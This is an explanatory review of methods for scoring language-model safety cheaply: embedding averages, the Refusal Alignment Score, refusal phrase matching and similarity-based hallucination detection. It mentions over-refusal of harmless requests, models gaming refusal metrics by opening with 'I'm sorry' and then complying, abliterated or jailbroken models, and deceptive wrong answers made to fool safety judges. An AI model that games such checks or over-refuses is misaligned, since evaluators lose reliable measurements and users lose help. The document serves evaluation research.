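| Closeness to the safe average | 0.509–0.545 | 0.457–0.501 | 0.358–0.405 |
| Length of the response | 0.529 | 0.595 | 0.554 |
| Twelve features of style | 0.561 | 0.640 | 0.615 |
| Safe average minus unsafe average | 0.588–0.622 | 0.668–0.738 | 0.754–0.793 |
| Trained linear classifier | 0.632–0.695 | 0.733–0.843 | 0.818–0.857 |

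On the human-labelled data, closeness to the safe average was about as good as guessing. After correction for multiple tests, two of the eight combinations of dataset and encoder were significantly below chance and one was above. A classifier using only surface features such as length, punctuation and list formatting did better in every case. On the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, the sleeper-agent detector's encoder scored the safe response higher 48.3 per cent of the time with the safe average alone, and 73.1 per cent of the time with the unsafe average subtracted.

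The Aegis results look worse because the safe average consistently ranked unsafe responses above safe ones. But they deserve less weight than the human-labelled results, since their labels came from language models and the prompts were unmatched. Reversing the score would help on Aegis but hurt on BeaverTails, and the evaluator would need unsafe examples to know whether to reverse it.

The geometry explains much of the failure. The safe and unsafe averages pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosines between 0.825 and 0.999, and the unsafe average often extended further along it. In 10 of the 12 combinations, the expected gap correctly predicted whether the AUC would be above or below 0.5. In the other two, the gap was close to zero. Refusals explain little of the failure, since excluding responses that opened with a stock refusal changed the AUC by at most 0.015 for either score.

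Subtracting the unsafe average still did better than chance (an AUC of 0.5) when Kadadekar fitted it on one dataset and tested it on another. Its AUC ranged from 0.53 to 0.70 across all 24 cases, while the AUC of the safe average ranged from 0.25 to 0.54.

### The cost of a 5 per cent limit

To see what these AUCs mean in practice, Kadadekar chose cut-offs that let at most 5 per cent of the unsafe responses in a separate validation set pass as safe. The score's usefulness then depends on how many safe responses pass. A random score would pass about 5 per cent of them.

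| Safe test responses that passed | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the safe average | 3.7–8.2% | 3.9–6.1% | 0.4–4.5% |
| Safe average minus unsafe average | 6.7–9.5% | 15.3–26.3% | 18.9–29.1% |

Subtracting the unsafe average helped on PKU-SafeRLHF and Aegis with every encoder. On BeaverTails, the improvement was small and uncertain. With the sleeper-agent detector's encoder, the share of safe responses that passed rose only from 8.2 to 8.4 per cent. Even the best result in the table has a false positive rate of 71 per cent, which would make a chatbot unusable. Kadadekar therefore recommends using these scores for diagnosis, not as filters.

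### How many unsafe examples are enough

Relatively few unsafe examples are enough for most of the improvement in ranking. Kadadekar kept the safe average from the training data and subtracted the average of a small set of labelled unsafe responses to other prompts. With 105 such responses, the AUC on BeaverTails was 0.571 to 0.612, close to the 0.588 to 0.622 with all the unsafe training responses. The AUC was 0.625 to 0.693 on PKU-SafeRLHF with 634 responses, and 0.720 to 0.791 on Aegis with 80.

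An evaluator with no labelled unsafe responses could subtract the average of unlabelled ones instead. If a share π of these are unsafe and the safe ones are like the labelled safe examples, then

safe average − unlabelled average = π × (safe average − unsafe average)

The difference points in the right direction, but it is small when unsafe responses are rare. In Kadadekar's data, the averages of the safe responses in the two samples were 0.6 to 1.4 times as far apart as the safe and unsafe averages. When 5 per cent of the unlabelled responses are unsafe (π = 0.05), the useful part of the difference is only 0.05 times the distance between the safe and unsafe averages, so the mismatch between the samples hides it. The AUC in that case was between 0.46 and 0.56. With BeaverTails' natural share of 57 per cent unsafe responses, it was 0.58 to 0.61, almost as good as with labels. Most real chatbots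 presumably produce a far smaller share of unsafe responses than BeaverTails contains.

The negative result concerns scoring responses by their cosine similarity to the raw average of safe embeddings. Kadadekar does not extend it to every method that learns only from safe examples. Some of these methods also model how safe responses vary, and flag responses in regions where safe ones are rare. The study did not test such methods, or encoders or classifiers trained specifically for safety. The linear classifier in the table shows that ordinary embeddings contain safety information that the raw average does not use.

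### Comparing a model's activations with a refusal direction

The same subtraction can score whole models. People publish many modified versions of open models, and generating and judging responses from each one takes time. In *RAS*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a Refusal Alignment Score that uses a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally at each layer) and requires no responses from the models being screened.

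The procedure starts with a reference model, the official release of a model family such as Llama 3.1 8B. Huang and colleagues feed it 11 harmless and 11 harmful prompts and record its activations at the last token of each prompt, just before it would begin to answer. At each layer, they subtract the average activation for the harmless prompts from the average for the harmful ones to get the "refusal direction". They then hand-pick a range of layers where this direction separates the two groups well, such as layers 22 to 30 for Llama.

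To measure a modified version, they feed it the harmful prompts, both plain and wrapped in a jailbreak (a framing such as role play meant to get round refusals). The model's alignment s is the average cosine between its activations and the reference's refusal direction, with equal weight for plain and jailbreak prompts. The score depends on how far this falls below the reference:

d = s(reference) − s(model)

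RAS = 100 / (1 + exp[5(γd/b − 0.75)])

The constants b and γ come from calibration models whose behaviour Huang and colleagues tested. For each family, b is the median drop among calibration models that comply with at least 80 per cent of harmful requests, and γ adjusts for how quickly compliance rises as alignment falls. With γ = 1, a model whose drop equals b scores 22. The reference has a drop of zero, so it always scores 97.7, even though the three official releases complied with 10.6, 23.0 and 23.6 per cent of harmful requests. Huang and colleagues warn that RAS is therefore not a probability of safe behaviour.

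RAS was validated on 18 models that had not been used for calibration, six from each of three families. The compliance rates came from a separate set of harmful requests and a language-model judge. RAS had a correlation of 0.934 with the share of requests that a model did not comply with, and it ordered 127 of the 153 pairs of models correctly. For five models from one family, it was 3 to 80 times faster than the behavioural test, if the compliance rates for calibration were already available.

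This is good evidence that RAS can find models whose refusals have been removed, but weaker evidence that it can make finer distinctions. With only six Gemma models, the confidence interval for the rank correlation included zero. Some of the test models were also "abliterated", meaning their internal representation of refusal had been deliberately weakened, so a score based on a refusal direction should find them easily.

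Huang and colleagues also removed refusal directions from Llama in 12 steps. Its alignment score fell from 0.24 to −0.16, while its compliance rose from 11 to 90 per cent. The score therefore responds to the removal of refusal directions, which is close to what it measures by design.

### Refusing and recognising harm

Huang and colleagues do not assume that their direction separates refusal from recognition of harm. A well-behaved reference model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, so the difference between its activations on the two kinds of request could reflect either.

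Experiments suggest that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined the activations of three chat models at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. When a model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for harmful requests it refused, but by the last formatting token they resembled those for harmless requests it accepted.

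In a further test, they appended a question to each request, such as whether the request could cause harm. Shifting a harmless request's activations along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Yes", while shifting them along the refusal direction left it at "No". They also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its internal representation of harm.

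RAS uses activations from the end of the formatted prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that models mainly encode refusal. This suggests that the score depends more on refusal than on whether the model recognises harm, although the two studies used different models.

A direction fitted to harmful and harmless prompts may also reflect their wording. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on models' final-layer activations to recognise malicious prompts. The classifiers were over 98 per cent accurate on test prompts from the training datasets, but only 0 to 43 per cent accurate on two unfamiliar sets of harmful prompts. When they replaced the harmful content but kept the phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread", the classifiers still classified most of the prompts as malicious. A simple classifier based on short word sequences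 did nearly as well as the activation-based ones on the original data.

RAS has some protection against this because its harmless and harmful prompts have a similar structure. The refusal directions from five sets of prompts had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.94, although Huang and colleagues tested this only on the Llama reference.

### Changes in behaviour without changes in score

RAS would not detect many changes in a model's behaviour. The score uses activations from before the first word of the answer, so it could miss a model that starts to refuse and then complies. It also doesn't measure how a modified model responds to harmless prompts, so a model that refused everything could keep a high score. A model could also become less truthful without becoming less likely to refuse.

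The calibration data include a clear failure. The scores below follow from the published alignments and the formula:

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Alignment | RAS | Harmful requests complied with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official release | 0.24 | 98 | 10.6% |
| Fireplace2 | 0.05 | 79 | 35.8% |
| Lexi-Uncensored-V2 | 0.00 | 68 | 93.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Uncensored | −0.10 | 35 | 63.3% |
| DarkIdol | −0.14 | 25 | 93.6% |

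Lexi-Uncensored-V2 complied with nearly every harmful request, yet it scores almost twice as high as a version that complied with fewer than two thirds. In the step-by-step experiment, the Llama model with about the same alignment as Lexi complied with only 45 per cent. The same drop in alignment can therefore mean more or less harmful behaviour, depending on the method used to modify the model.

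The score can also fall when behaviour improves. A version of Gemma trained on another model's reasoning complied with 7.6 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 23.0 per cent for the official release, but its alignment was lower and the formula gives it 86 instead of 97.7. In principle, rotating all of a model's activations and adjusting its weights to compensate would change the cosines with the original refusal direction but leave the model's answers exactly the same. Ordinary fine-tuning is not designed to do this, but Huang and colleagues require a model's internal coordinates to be compatible with those of its reference.

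*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) measures how far apart a model's activations for harmful and benign prompts are, using a direction fitted to that model. DarkIdol passed this check easily, with the two groups 5.45 standard deviations apart, although it complied with 97 per cent of harmful requests in Messenger's test. Messenger concludes that checks based only on middle-layer activations cannot detect modifications like DarkIdol's.

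RAS gives DarkIdol a low score, so the change seems to show up somewhere in its activations. Fine-tuning may have shifted the activations for all prompts in a similar way. Such a shift cancels out when Messenger compares the two groups, but it changes the cosines that RAS uses. The two methods also use different prompts and layers, so the published results are not enough to tell which difference matters.

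## Counting refusals by their wording

RAS uses a model's activations to estimate how readily it refuses. An older and much simpler method searches the model's answers for phrases from a reference list of typical refusals, such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". An answer scores 1 if it contains any of these phrases and 0 otherwise. When all the requests are harmful, the share of answers that score 1 often serves as a measure of safety.

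Phrase matching takes little compute and is repeatable, but it can count an answer as a refusal just because it contains a listed phrase, and it can miss refusals that are worded differently. Here are four invented answers to the question "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?"

| Answer | Listed phrase | Phrase matching counts it as | What it really is |
|---|---|---|---|
| I'm sorry about your shirt! Blot the stain, cover it with salt and rinse it in cold water. | "I'm sorry" | Refusal | Full answer |
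| I cannot recommend hot water, which sets the stain. Soak the shirt in cold water with detergent. | "I cannot" | Refusal | Full answer |
| That is really a question for a dry cleaner. | None | Answer | Refusal |
| Red wine and cotton both have a long history. | None | Answer | Useless reply |

When requests are harmful, errors like the first two make a model look safer than it is, and errors like the last two make it look more dangerous. The two kinds can cancel out, so a refusal rate can be roughly right even when many individual labels are wrong.

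### Why refusal and harmfulness need separate scores

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied how 13 chat models represent refusal internally, and gave each answer two scores. The refusal score was 1 if the answer contained a phrase from a list of refusal phrases. The safety score was 1 if Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to detect harmful content, classified the answer as safe. They used both because phrase matching detects memorised refusals well but does not show whether an answer is coherent or harmful.

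The two scores can disagree in either direction. An answer that opens with an apology and then helps with something harmful gets 1 for refusal and 0 for safety. Gibberish gets 0 for refusal and, presumably, 1 for safety.

Even a genuine refusal may have nothing to do with safety. *SCANS* (Cao, Yang and Zhao, 2024) presents a way to make models refuse fewer harmless requests. In one example, a user asks Llama 2 how to "kill the lights" in a room. The model apologises and declines to explain "how to harm or destroy any living thing, including lights in a room". Phrase matching correctly labels this a refusal, but refusing a harmless request doesn't make anyone safer.

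An answer that fails to refuse a harmful request is not necessarily harmful. For *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026), human auditors examined 44 answers that did not effectively refuse harmful prompts. They judged 25 to be harmful or enabling and nine to be mixed or leaky refusals, so counting all 44 as harmful would have considerably overstated the number of harmful answers.

Researchers also disagree about what a refusal is. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) counts any answer in which the assistant states that it cannot, will not or may not do what the user asked, even if it then does it. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) counts an answer as fulfilling the request if it contains substantial content that directly helps, even if disclaimers or refusals come first. It counts every other answer as a refusal, including one that begins with "Sure" and then provides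 nothing useful. Phrase matching comes closer to measuring the first definition, although the second is more relevant to safety.

Scoring harmfulness separately can also fail. Researchers reported in 2025 that some models respond to harmful requests with deliberately wrong answers that look harmful, which misleads judges that rely on surface content.

### Comparing evaluators with human labels

SORRY-Bench includes one of the larger comparisons of automatic evaluators. Its base set contains 440 unsafe requests, ten for each of 44 topics. For each request, Xie and colleagues collected eight answers from different models to the original wording and eight to versions that changed its style, language or format. Six of the researchers labelled all 7,040 answers by hand and classed 69.6 per cent as refusals. They used 2,640 labels to train evaluators and the other 4,400 to test them.

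Raw agreement would be misleading here, because an evaluator that called every answer a refusal would be right about 70 per cent of the time. Xie and colleagues therefore used Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement to expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and the evaluator that always answers "refusal" gets 0. In the table, "prompted" means the researchers gave a general-purpose model instructions for judging, and "fine-tuned" means they trained it on the human labels.

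| Evaluator | Kappa | Approximate time per run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned | 0.84 | 112 seconds |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 0.81 | 11 seconds |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.79 | 260 seconds |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.75 | 4 seconds |
| Llama 3 70B, prompted | 0.72 | 100 seconds |
| WildGuard, a ready-made safety classifier | 0.61 | 13 seconds |
| Llama 3 8B, prompted | 0.39 | 12 seconds |
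| Llama Guard 2 | 0.39 | 13 seconds |
| Phrase matching | 0.37 | about 0 seconds |

Phrase matching did far worse than the best evaluators, though about as well as a small prompted model. When the researchers asked that small model to reason step by step, its kappa fell to −0.51, because the unsafe request often led it to refuse to judge the answer. Llama Guard 2 was hardly better than phrase matching. This doesn't discredit the safety score Arditi and colleagues used, because Meta trained Llama Guard 2 to recognise harmful content, while the labels in SORRY-Bench record whether an answer fulfilled the request.

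Two features of the test probably widened the gap. Half of the answers were to altered requests, which some models just repeated or answered with nonsense. SORRY-Bench counts both as refusals, but no list of phrases would match them. The fine-tuned evaluators had also trained on other answers to the same 440 requests, labelled by the same people, which gave them an advantage.

A later test on different data suggests that the advantage was not decisive. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared evaluators on 200 answers from 32 models. Two annotators labelled the answers independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. The fine-tuned SORRY-Bench judge had a kappa of 0.80 with the final labels, almost the same as on its own test set, but GPT-4o had a higher kappa of 0.88.

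Phrase matching with a list of 31 phrases had a precision of 93.0 per cent, but its recall was only 56.4 per cent because it missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly those worded indirectly. These figures imply that it flagged 57 of the 200 answers, 53 of them correctly, so it would have reported a refusal rate of 28.5 per cent when the true rate was 47 per cent. It agreed with the human labels on 155 answers, or 77.5 per cent. Chance agreement was 51.3 per cent, which gives a kappa of 0.54.

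No evaluator can be expected to reach a kappa of 1, since people disagree too. The two annotators in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* had a kappa of 0.81 before their discussion. The human auditors in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* reached 0.78 overall, but only 0.49 on Arabic written in Latin letters. On ordinary English, a good trained judge now agrees with people nearly as often as they agree with each other. Two annotators agreed 97.9 per cent of the time on English answers to XSTest, a set of plainly unsafe requests and harmless ones that resemble them. *Which Words a Model Fears* compared seven automatic evaluators on 2,250 of these answers, and the best matched the human label 95.1 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.90.

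### Hedged answers labelled as refusals

Adding a language-model judge to phrase matching does not always solve the problem. *The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) asked 26 models survey questions about values in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa, to be answered on a scale. The researchers first searched the replies for common refusal phrases, then had a small language model, Gemma 3 4B, read each whole reply and decide whether it was a non-answer. The resulting errors therefore don't measure phrase matching alone.

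Three people checked a random sample of 500 responses that the judge had labelled as refusals. By majority vote, 136 of the responses (27.2 per cent) contained a substantive answer. The three raters agreed almost perfectly, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.976, so these were not borderline cases.

Zahraei and colleagues had also written a rule-based screen to find such mistakes. It flagged 138 of the 500 answers, and the human majority agreed with 123 of those flags. It classed another 345 as clear refusals, and the majority never disagreed. The researchers then ran it on all 218,901 answers that the judge had labelled as refusals, and it flagged 79,818 of them (36.5 per cent) as probably not refusals. If its flags were as accurate there as in the sample, about a third of the labels were wrong. However, the sample may not have represented the full set well, because the screen flagged only 27.6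 per cent of the sample, and chance would not normally explain so large a difference.

The disputed answers followed three patterns. Some models said they lacked survey data but gave an estimate anyway. Others were told to answer as a resident of a particular country but answered as an AI assistant, which the judge mistook for refusal. A third group refused to give a personal opinion but supplied the requested number as a hypothetical. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that refusal is a matter of degree, which a yes-or-no label hides.

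The paper's main finding survived the correction. It concerns what models would have answered to questions they refused. For each refusal, the researchers took the probabilities that the model gave to the permitted answers at the start of its reply and computed their average. They scored this prediction against the average human answer:

score = 1 − |prediction − human average| / length of the scale

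On 29 sensitive questions, these hidden predictions matched the human data better than the answers models gave freely. The gap was 0.025 with the original labels and 0.030 after the researchers excluded every answer the screen had flagged. They suggest that the mislabelled answers had diluted the effect. On a broader set of 222 questions, the gap in this score was not significant before or after the correction.

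The correction mattered more for claims about refusal rates. Before it, the refusal rate averaged over the 26 models was 7.3 percentage points higher on sensitive questions than on benign ones. The correction reduced this gap to 6.2 points. The gap fell from 20.5 points to 1.9 for FANAR-1.9B, a small Arabic model, and from 27.3 to 11.6 for Aya Expanse 8B. Both models tend to write long, hedged answers that wander off topic, and the judge often labelled these as refusals. Anyone comparing individual models by the original labels would have misread this difference in writing style as one in caution.

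### Where phrase matching works

Several studies have found phrase matching accurate enough for their purposes. Cao and colleagues hired three people to judge answers from Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B to requests from XSTest and OKTest, two test sets consisting mostly of harmless requests that sound harmful. The refusal rates from phrase matching were close to those from the human judges. Similar rates are limited evidence of accuracy, because the two methods could still disagree about which answers are refusals. If a model refuses 20 of 100 requests, and phrase matching misses ten of those refusals but wrongly flags ten other answers as refusals, it still gives a refusal rate of 20 per cent.

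Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, also tried to reduce refusals of harmless requests in Llama and Gemma models. They checked some answers by hand and found that phrase matching caught most refusals of harmless requests that sounded harmful. On harmful requests, they found what they call a minor gap between phrase matching and human labels, so they used WildGuard to judge answers to harmful requests in their main experiment. They kept phrase matching for other experiments, where they were mainly interested in trends.

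*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports perfect precision for a phrase-based detector on 504 answers from two models. The detector had flagged half of these answers, and all the flagged ones were refusals by the paper's broad definition, which included replies that asked for clarification instead of doing the task. Precision also doesn't measure how many refusals a detector misses.

The position of the phrase helps explain when the method works. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) describes a hand check of 67 answers that a phrase filter had flagged in a study of bias, of which 63 were refusals. The phrase came at the start of 54 answers, all of them refusals. It came later in the other 13, four of which were substantive answers of 495 to 1,353 characters. Counting only opening phrases would have removed all four errors but would also have missed nine refusals. All 63 refusals came from one model,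 Llama 3.1.

Chat models often have a favourite way to begin a refusal. Arditi and colleagues found that Llama and Gemma models typically started with "I cannot", Yi models with "I'm sorry", and Qwen models with "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". The openings were so regular that the researchers could estimate the chance of a refusal before the model had written anything. They added up the probabilities of the first tokens that usually begin a refusal, called the sum P, and computed

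refusal metric = log(P / (1 − P))

The metric is positive when P is above one half. For Gemma, the only token on the list was "I". This was enough to separate harmful from harmless instructions for the two-billion-parameter model, because that model rarely began a helpful answer with "I". If a model often began helpful answers with "I'd suggest", the same metric would count those answers as refusals.

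A phrase list can be quite accurate for a single model family that refuses in stock phrases, especially if somebody has checked the list against that family's answers. But when *A Blind Spot in Alignment* tested a fixed list on 32 models, the list missed nearly half of the refusals.

### When training changes the phrases

Even a list that works well for one model can stop working when the model changes. Cao and colleagues noticed that their models used more fixed phrases to refuse after activation steering. This made phrase matching more accurate on the modified models, which they took as support for using it. But it makes comparisons with the original models less fair. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests both before and after a modification, but the number of refusals containing a listed phrase rises from 60 to 78. Phrase matching would show an 18-percentage-point improvement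 in safety, although the model refuses just as often as before.

The opposite happens if training discourages the listed phrases. A developer who wants fewer needless refusals, and measures them by phrase matching, may end up with a model that says "Perhaps we could talk about something else" instead of "I'm sorry". The measured refusal rate falls, but users still don't get an answer.

If an evaluator knows the precision and recall of a phrase list from a labelled sample, the count can be corrected:

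estimated refusals = flagged answers × precision / recall

For the 200 answers in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, this gives 57 × 0.930 / 0.564, or 94, which is the true number by construction. On new answers the correction works only if precision and recall stay the same. Training can change both, so the evaluator would have to label a new sample after each round.

Rewarding refusal phrases directly would be worse, because a model could earn the full reward by opening every answer with "I'm sorry" and then answering as before. This is a case of causal Goodhart. A model may also learn to give stock refusals to everything, which has happened in training with similarity rewards.

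Strong steering can produce incoherent text that phrase matching misclassifies as a refusal or a helpful answer. When Cao and colleagues deliberately set the steering too high, one refusal turned into a loop of "I cannot fulfill your request" and "I am not able", which phrase matching counts as a refusal. A user who asked for help with a meeting agenda got "Introduction" as the first, second and third items, which phrase matching counts as a helpful answer. The researchers used these extreme settings to show what goes wrong, but Arditi and colleagues thought a refusal score was not enough for this kind of incoherent output.

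Phrase matching may also understate the effect of smaller modifications. Wang and colleagues measured how often Llama 2 7B complied with harmful requests before and after they reduced its refusals of harmless ones. The rate rose from 2.3 to 3.1 per cent when measured by phrase matching, and from 1.6 to 5.4 per cent when measured by WildGuard. If both measurements used the same 128 test requests, as the descriptions suggest, the modification added one harmful answer by the first measure and five by the second. These numbers are too small to prove much, but an evaluator who relied only on phrase matching would have seen almost no loss of safety.

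## Detecting false statements by similarity to a source document

Many chatbots search a collection of documents before they answer and pass the relevant passages to the language model. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, should reduce hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or that the source does not support. However, the model can still misread or ignore the passages.

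A cheap way to look for such errors is to compare the answer's embedding with the embeddings of the document's sentences. A faithful answer restates something in the document, so it should lie close to at least one sentence, while an invented answer should lie farther away. If z is the answer's embedding and d₁ to dₘ are those of the sentences, all of length 1, then

distance = 1 − the largest z · dᵢ

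The detector flags every answer whose distance from the source document reaches a cut-off. Each question has its own source document, so a faithful answer is not penalized for being on an unusual topic, as it was with the safe average. But false answers can be on topic too. If a document says a bridge opened in 1932 and an answer says 1923, only one number differs, and such a change often has little effect on the embedding.

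Even a perfect detector of this kind would measure whether the document supports a statement, not whether the statement is true. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) distinguishes answers that contradict the source from answers that add to it. The additions may be true, as when an answer about *Pride and Prejudice* gives a completion date that the document leaves out.

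### Choosing the cut-off by conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets the cut-off so that the detector catches a chosen share of false answers, such as 95 per cent. The evaluator collects n false answers, computes their distances and sorts them from lowest to highest. If α is the share of false answers that the detector may miss, here 0.05, the cut-off is the distance at position

k = α(n + 1), rounded down

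With 99 false answers, k is 5. A new false answer of the same kind is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions before, between and after those 99, so it has a 5 per cent chance of falling below the fifth-lowest distance, where the detector would miss it. This holds for any distribution of distances.

The guarantee holds only if new false answers resemble the calibration answers, and it does not cover faithful answers. A detector with a useless score can meet the 95 per cent target by flagging nearly every answer, so the false positive rate shows whether the detector works.

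A few well-disguised errors can ruin that rate. Suppose 94 of 100 false answers have a distance of 0.6, the other six have a distance of 0.1, and every faithful answer has a distance of 0.2. The AUC is high, at 0.94. But to catch 95 false answers, the evaluator must lower the cut-off to 0.1, which makes the detector flag every faithful answer as well.

*TRAQ* applies the same statistics to retrieval-based question answering to produce a set of answers that, with high probability, contains a correct one.

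### The Semantic Illusion

Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, applied conformal calibration to a detector that averages three scores. The first is the embedding distance described above. The second comes from an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. The third is the share of the answer's content words that have little overlap with the document. Sinha used about 240 to 630 examples from each of four datasets. With the cut-off set to catch about 95 per cent of false answers, the first version of the paper reported these results:

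| Dataset | Origin of the false answers | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Sinha swapped answers between questions | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT wrote them | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Several language models made errors in ordinary tasks | 88% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 made errors in biographies | 50% |

The detector looked perfect because the swapped answers were on different topics from the source documents. A question about a bridge might get an answer about a football league, which is far from every sentence in the bridge document. Catching such answers required only detecting a change of topic, and Sinha acknowledges that swapping guarantees semantic distance. Calibrating on them would also set the cut-off too high for subtler errors. If the swapped answers lie at distances of about 0.8, a cut-off that catches 95 per cent of them could miss every wrong date. The guarantee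 would not apply to wrong dates, because they are a different kind of error from the swapped answers.

Sinha concludes that developers should stop using cosine similarity for safety. The paper argues that the task itself is solvable, because GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, had a false positive rate of only 7 per cent when it judged answers from HaluEval.

### Problems with the numbers

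The comparison with the judge is unfair. According to the first version of the paper, the judge caught only 67 per cent of the false answers, while the embedding method had to catch 95 per cent. When the embedding method also had to catch only 67 per cent, its false positive rate was about 78 per cent, rather than 100. The judge's rate of 7 per cent is still far lower, but that figure is imprecise. Its confidence interval runs from 3.4 to 13.7 per cent, and an appendix gives the rate as 11 per cent.

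A revision that Sinha posted a day later obscures this difference. It lists the judge's 7 per cent in a column for the false positive rate when 95 per cent of false answers are caught, and gives the judge an F1 of 0.91. A judge that catches 67 per cent of false answers cannot have an F1 above 0.80, even with perfect precision, so the figures in the two versions cannot come from the same result.

The revision also claims that only reasoning-based methods had a false positive rate below 100 per cent on HaluEval, but in the first version an ensemble of entailment models reached 57 per cent. That is still far too high for a working product, but it shows that not every semantic method failed equally.

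The embeddings did worse than chance when they caught 67 per cent of false answers and flagged 78 per cent of faithful ones, because flagging 67 per cent of all answers at random would catch as many false answers and flag only 67 per cent of faithful ones. The revision gives the embedding score an AUC of 0.72 and the average of the three scores an AUC of 0.81. A score that catches at most 67 per cent of false answers until it flags 78 per cent of faithful ones, and at most 95 per cent after that, has an AUC of at most 0.78 × 0.67 + 0.22 × 0.95, or 0.73. The embedding score is just within that limit, but the averaged score exceeds it and so cannot have had the same trade-off.

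One possible explanation is that the detector flagged the wrong end of the scale. In the revision, a higher score means that an answer is more likely to be false, but the stated rule flags answers at or below the cut-off. Taken literally, the rule would flag nearly all faithful answers whenever the score worked well. The 0 per cent on swapped answers suggests that the program had the direction right at least there. The first version also claims that the score runs in the opposite direction on WikiBio, but the averages it reports are higher for false answers on both datasets it compares.

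The WikiBio result is also weak because the dataset contains so few faithful biographies. Sinha counts 92 per cent of the 238 biographies as hallucinated, which leaves only about 19 from which to estimate a false positive rate.

### How HaluEval's errors were made

ChatGPT wrote most of the hallucinations in *HaluEval* on request, although Sinha presents the dataset as a source of real hallucinations from models trained on human preferences. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a question, the right answer and some background knowledge, and told it to act as a "hallucination answer generator". The false answer had to sound plausible and be at most about five words longer than the right one. In one example, the question is which political party the man who opened a spa centre belonged to. The right answer is "Conservative" and the false one is "Labour Party".

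Li and colleagues generated two false answers to each question using differently structured instructions, then prompted ChatGPT to pick the one that was more plausible and closer to the right answer. The benchmark therefore favours errors that should be hard to detect with a similarity score. It may be a good stress test, but a detector's failure rate on it does not show how often the detector would fail on a chatbot's ordinary mistakes.

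HaluEval also includes 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses to general requests. Human labellers found hallucinations in 977 of them. The requests had no source documents, so a detector that compares answers with documents could not use these responses in the same way.

RAGTruth is the best of Sinha's four datasets for judging how the detector would perform in practice, because it contains errors that several models made without being asked to. A false positive rate of 88 per cent on this dataset would make the detector useless. This result supports Sinha's conclusion better than the more dramatic HaluEval result does, although the doubts about the calculation apply to both.

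### Other tests of embeddings

*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) found that the cosine similarity between question and answer embeddings separated right from false answers in HaluEval with an AUC of 0.941. Sinha compared answers with the document instead of the question, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. But Marín's result makes it hard to argue that embeddings in general cannot detect HaluEval's errors.

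To test whether the result held for other errors, Marín wrote 212 questions in nine fields, including medicine, finance and programming. A non-expert answered them from memory, and Marín matched the lengths of the false and correct answers. A language model also wrote false answers to the same questions on request. The table shows how often the correct answer was closer to the question than the false one was. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

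| Encoder | Human guesses | Model's false answers | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 69.3% | 72.6% | 95.4% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 78.3% | 75.9% | 97.2% |
| bge-small-en-v1.5 | 71.7% | 73.1% | 96.6% |
| gte-small | 69.3% | 73.6% | 88.4% |

Marín argues that HaluEval is easier because text written on request carries traces of the instruction. The middle column is evidence against this, since a model also wrote those answers on request and they were about as hard to detect as the human guesses. The cause must be something more specific to HaluEval. Its right and false answers were chosen to resemble each other, but with all-mpnet their average cosine was only 0.10, not far above the 0.02 that Parupudi measured for random pairs of texts.

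A detector can do well without comparing any facts if, for example, the false answers in a dataset tend to be longer than the faithful ones. Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, found that incorrect answers tend to be longer, both in HaluEval and in their own data. On three question-answering datasets, using the average length of ten sampled answers to detect errors gave a mean AUC of 0.72 for a Llama model and 0.71 for a Mistral model. Semantic entropy, a well-known measure of how much the meanings of sampled answers vary, reached 0.77 and 0.73. In *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026), the false answers in a financial dataset of 15,443 pairs averaged 76.5 words, compared with 35.0 for the faithful ones.

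Answer length can also distort the labels researchers use to test detectors. Many studies count an answer as false if its ROUGE-L score against a short reference answer is below 0.3. Janiak and colleagues found that answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below that limit, whether or not they were correct. When the researchers repeated the sentences in the answers, which added no facts, the measured AUC on one dataset rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

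Other evidence suggests that embeddings mostly detect false answers that stray from the subject. Marín's non-expert explained the gene-editing tool CRISPR as a way to correct protein folding, which brought in vocabulary from a neighbouring field. In fields where errors tended to be like this, the correct answer was closer to the question 87.8 per cent of the time. In fields with a fixed style of explanation, such as programming, the figure was 56.9 per cent. For example, the non-expert described a database command wrongly but in the usual terms for database commands.

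On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, the false answers were usually closer to the question than the true ones, with an AUC of 0.365. An entailment model did even worse, at 0.311. Marín attributes this partly to the style of the true answers, which are longer and more hedged.

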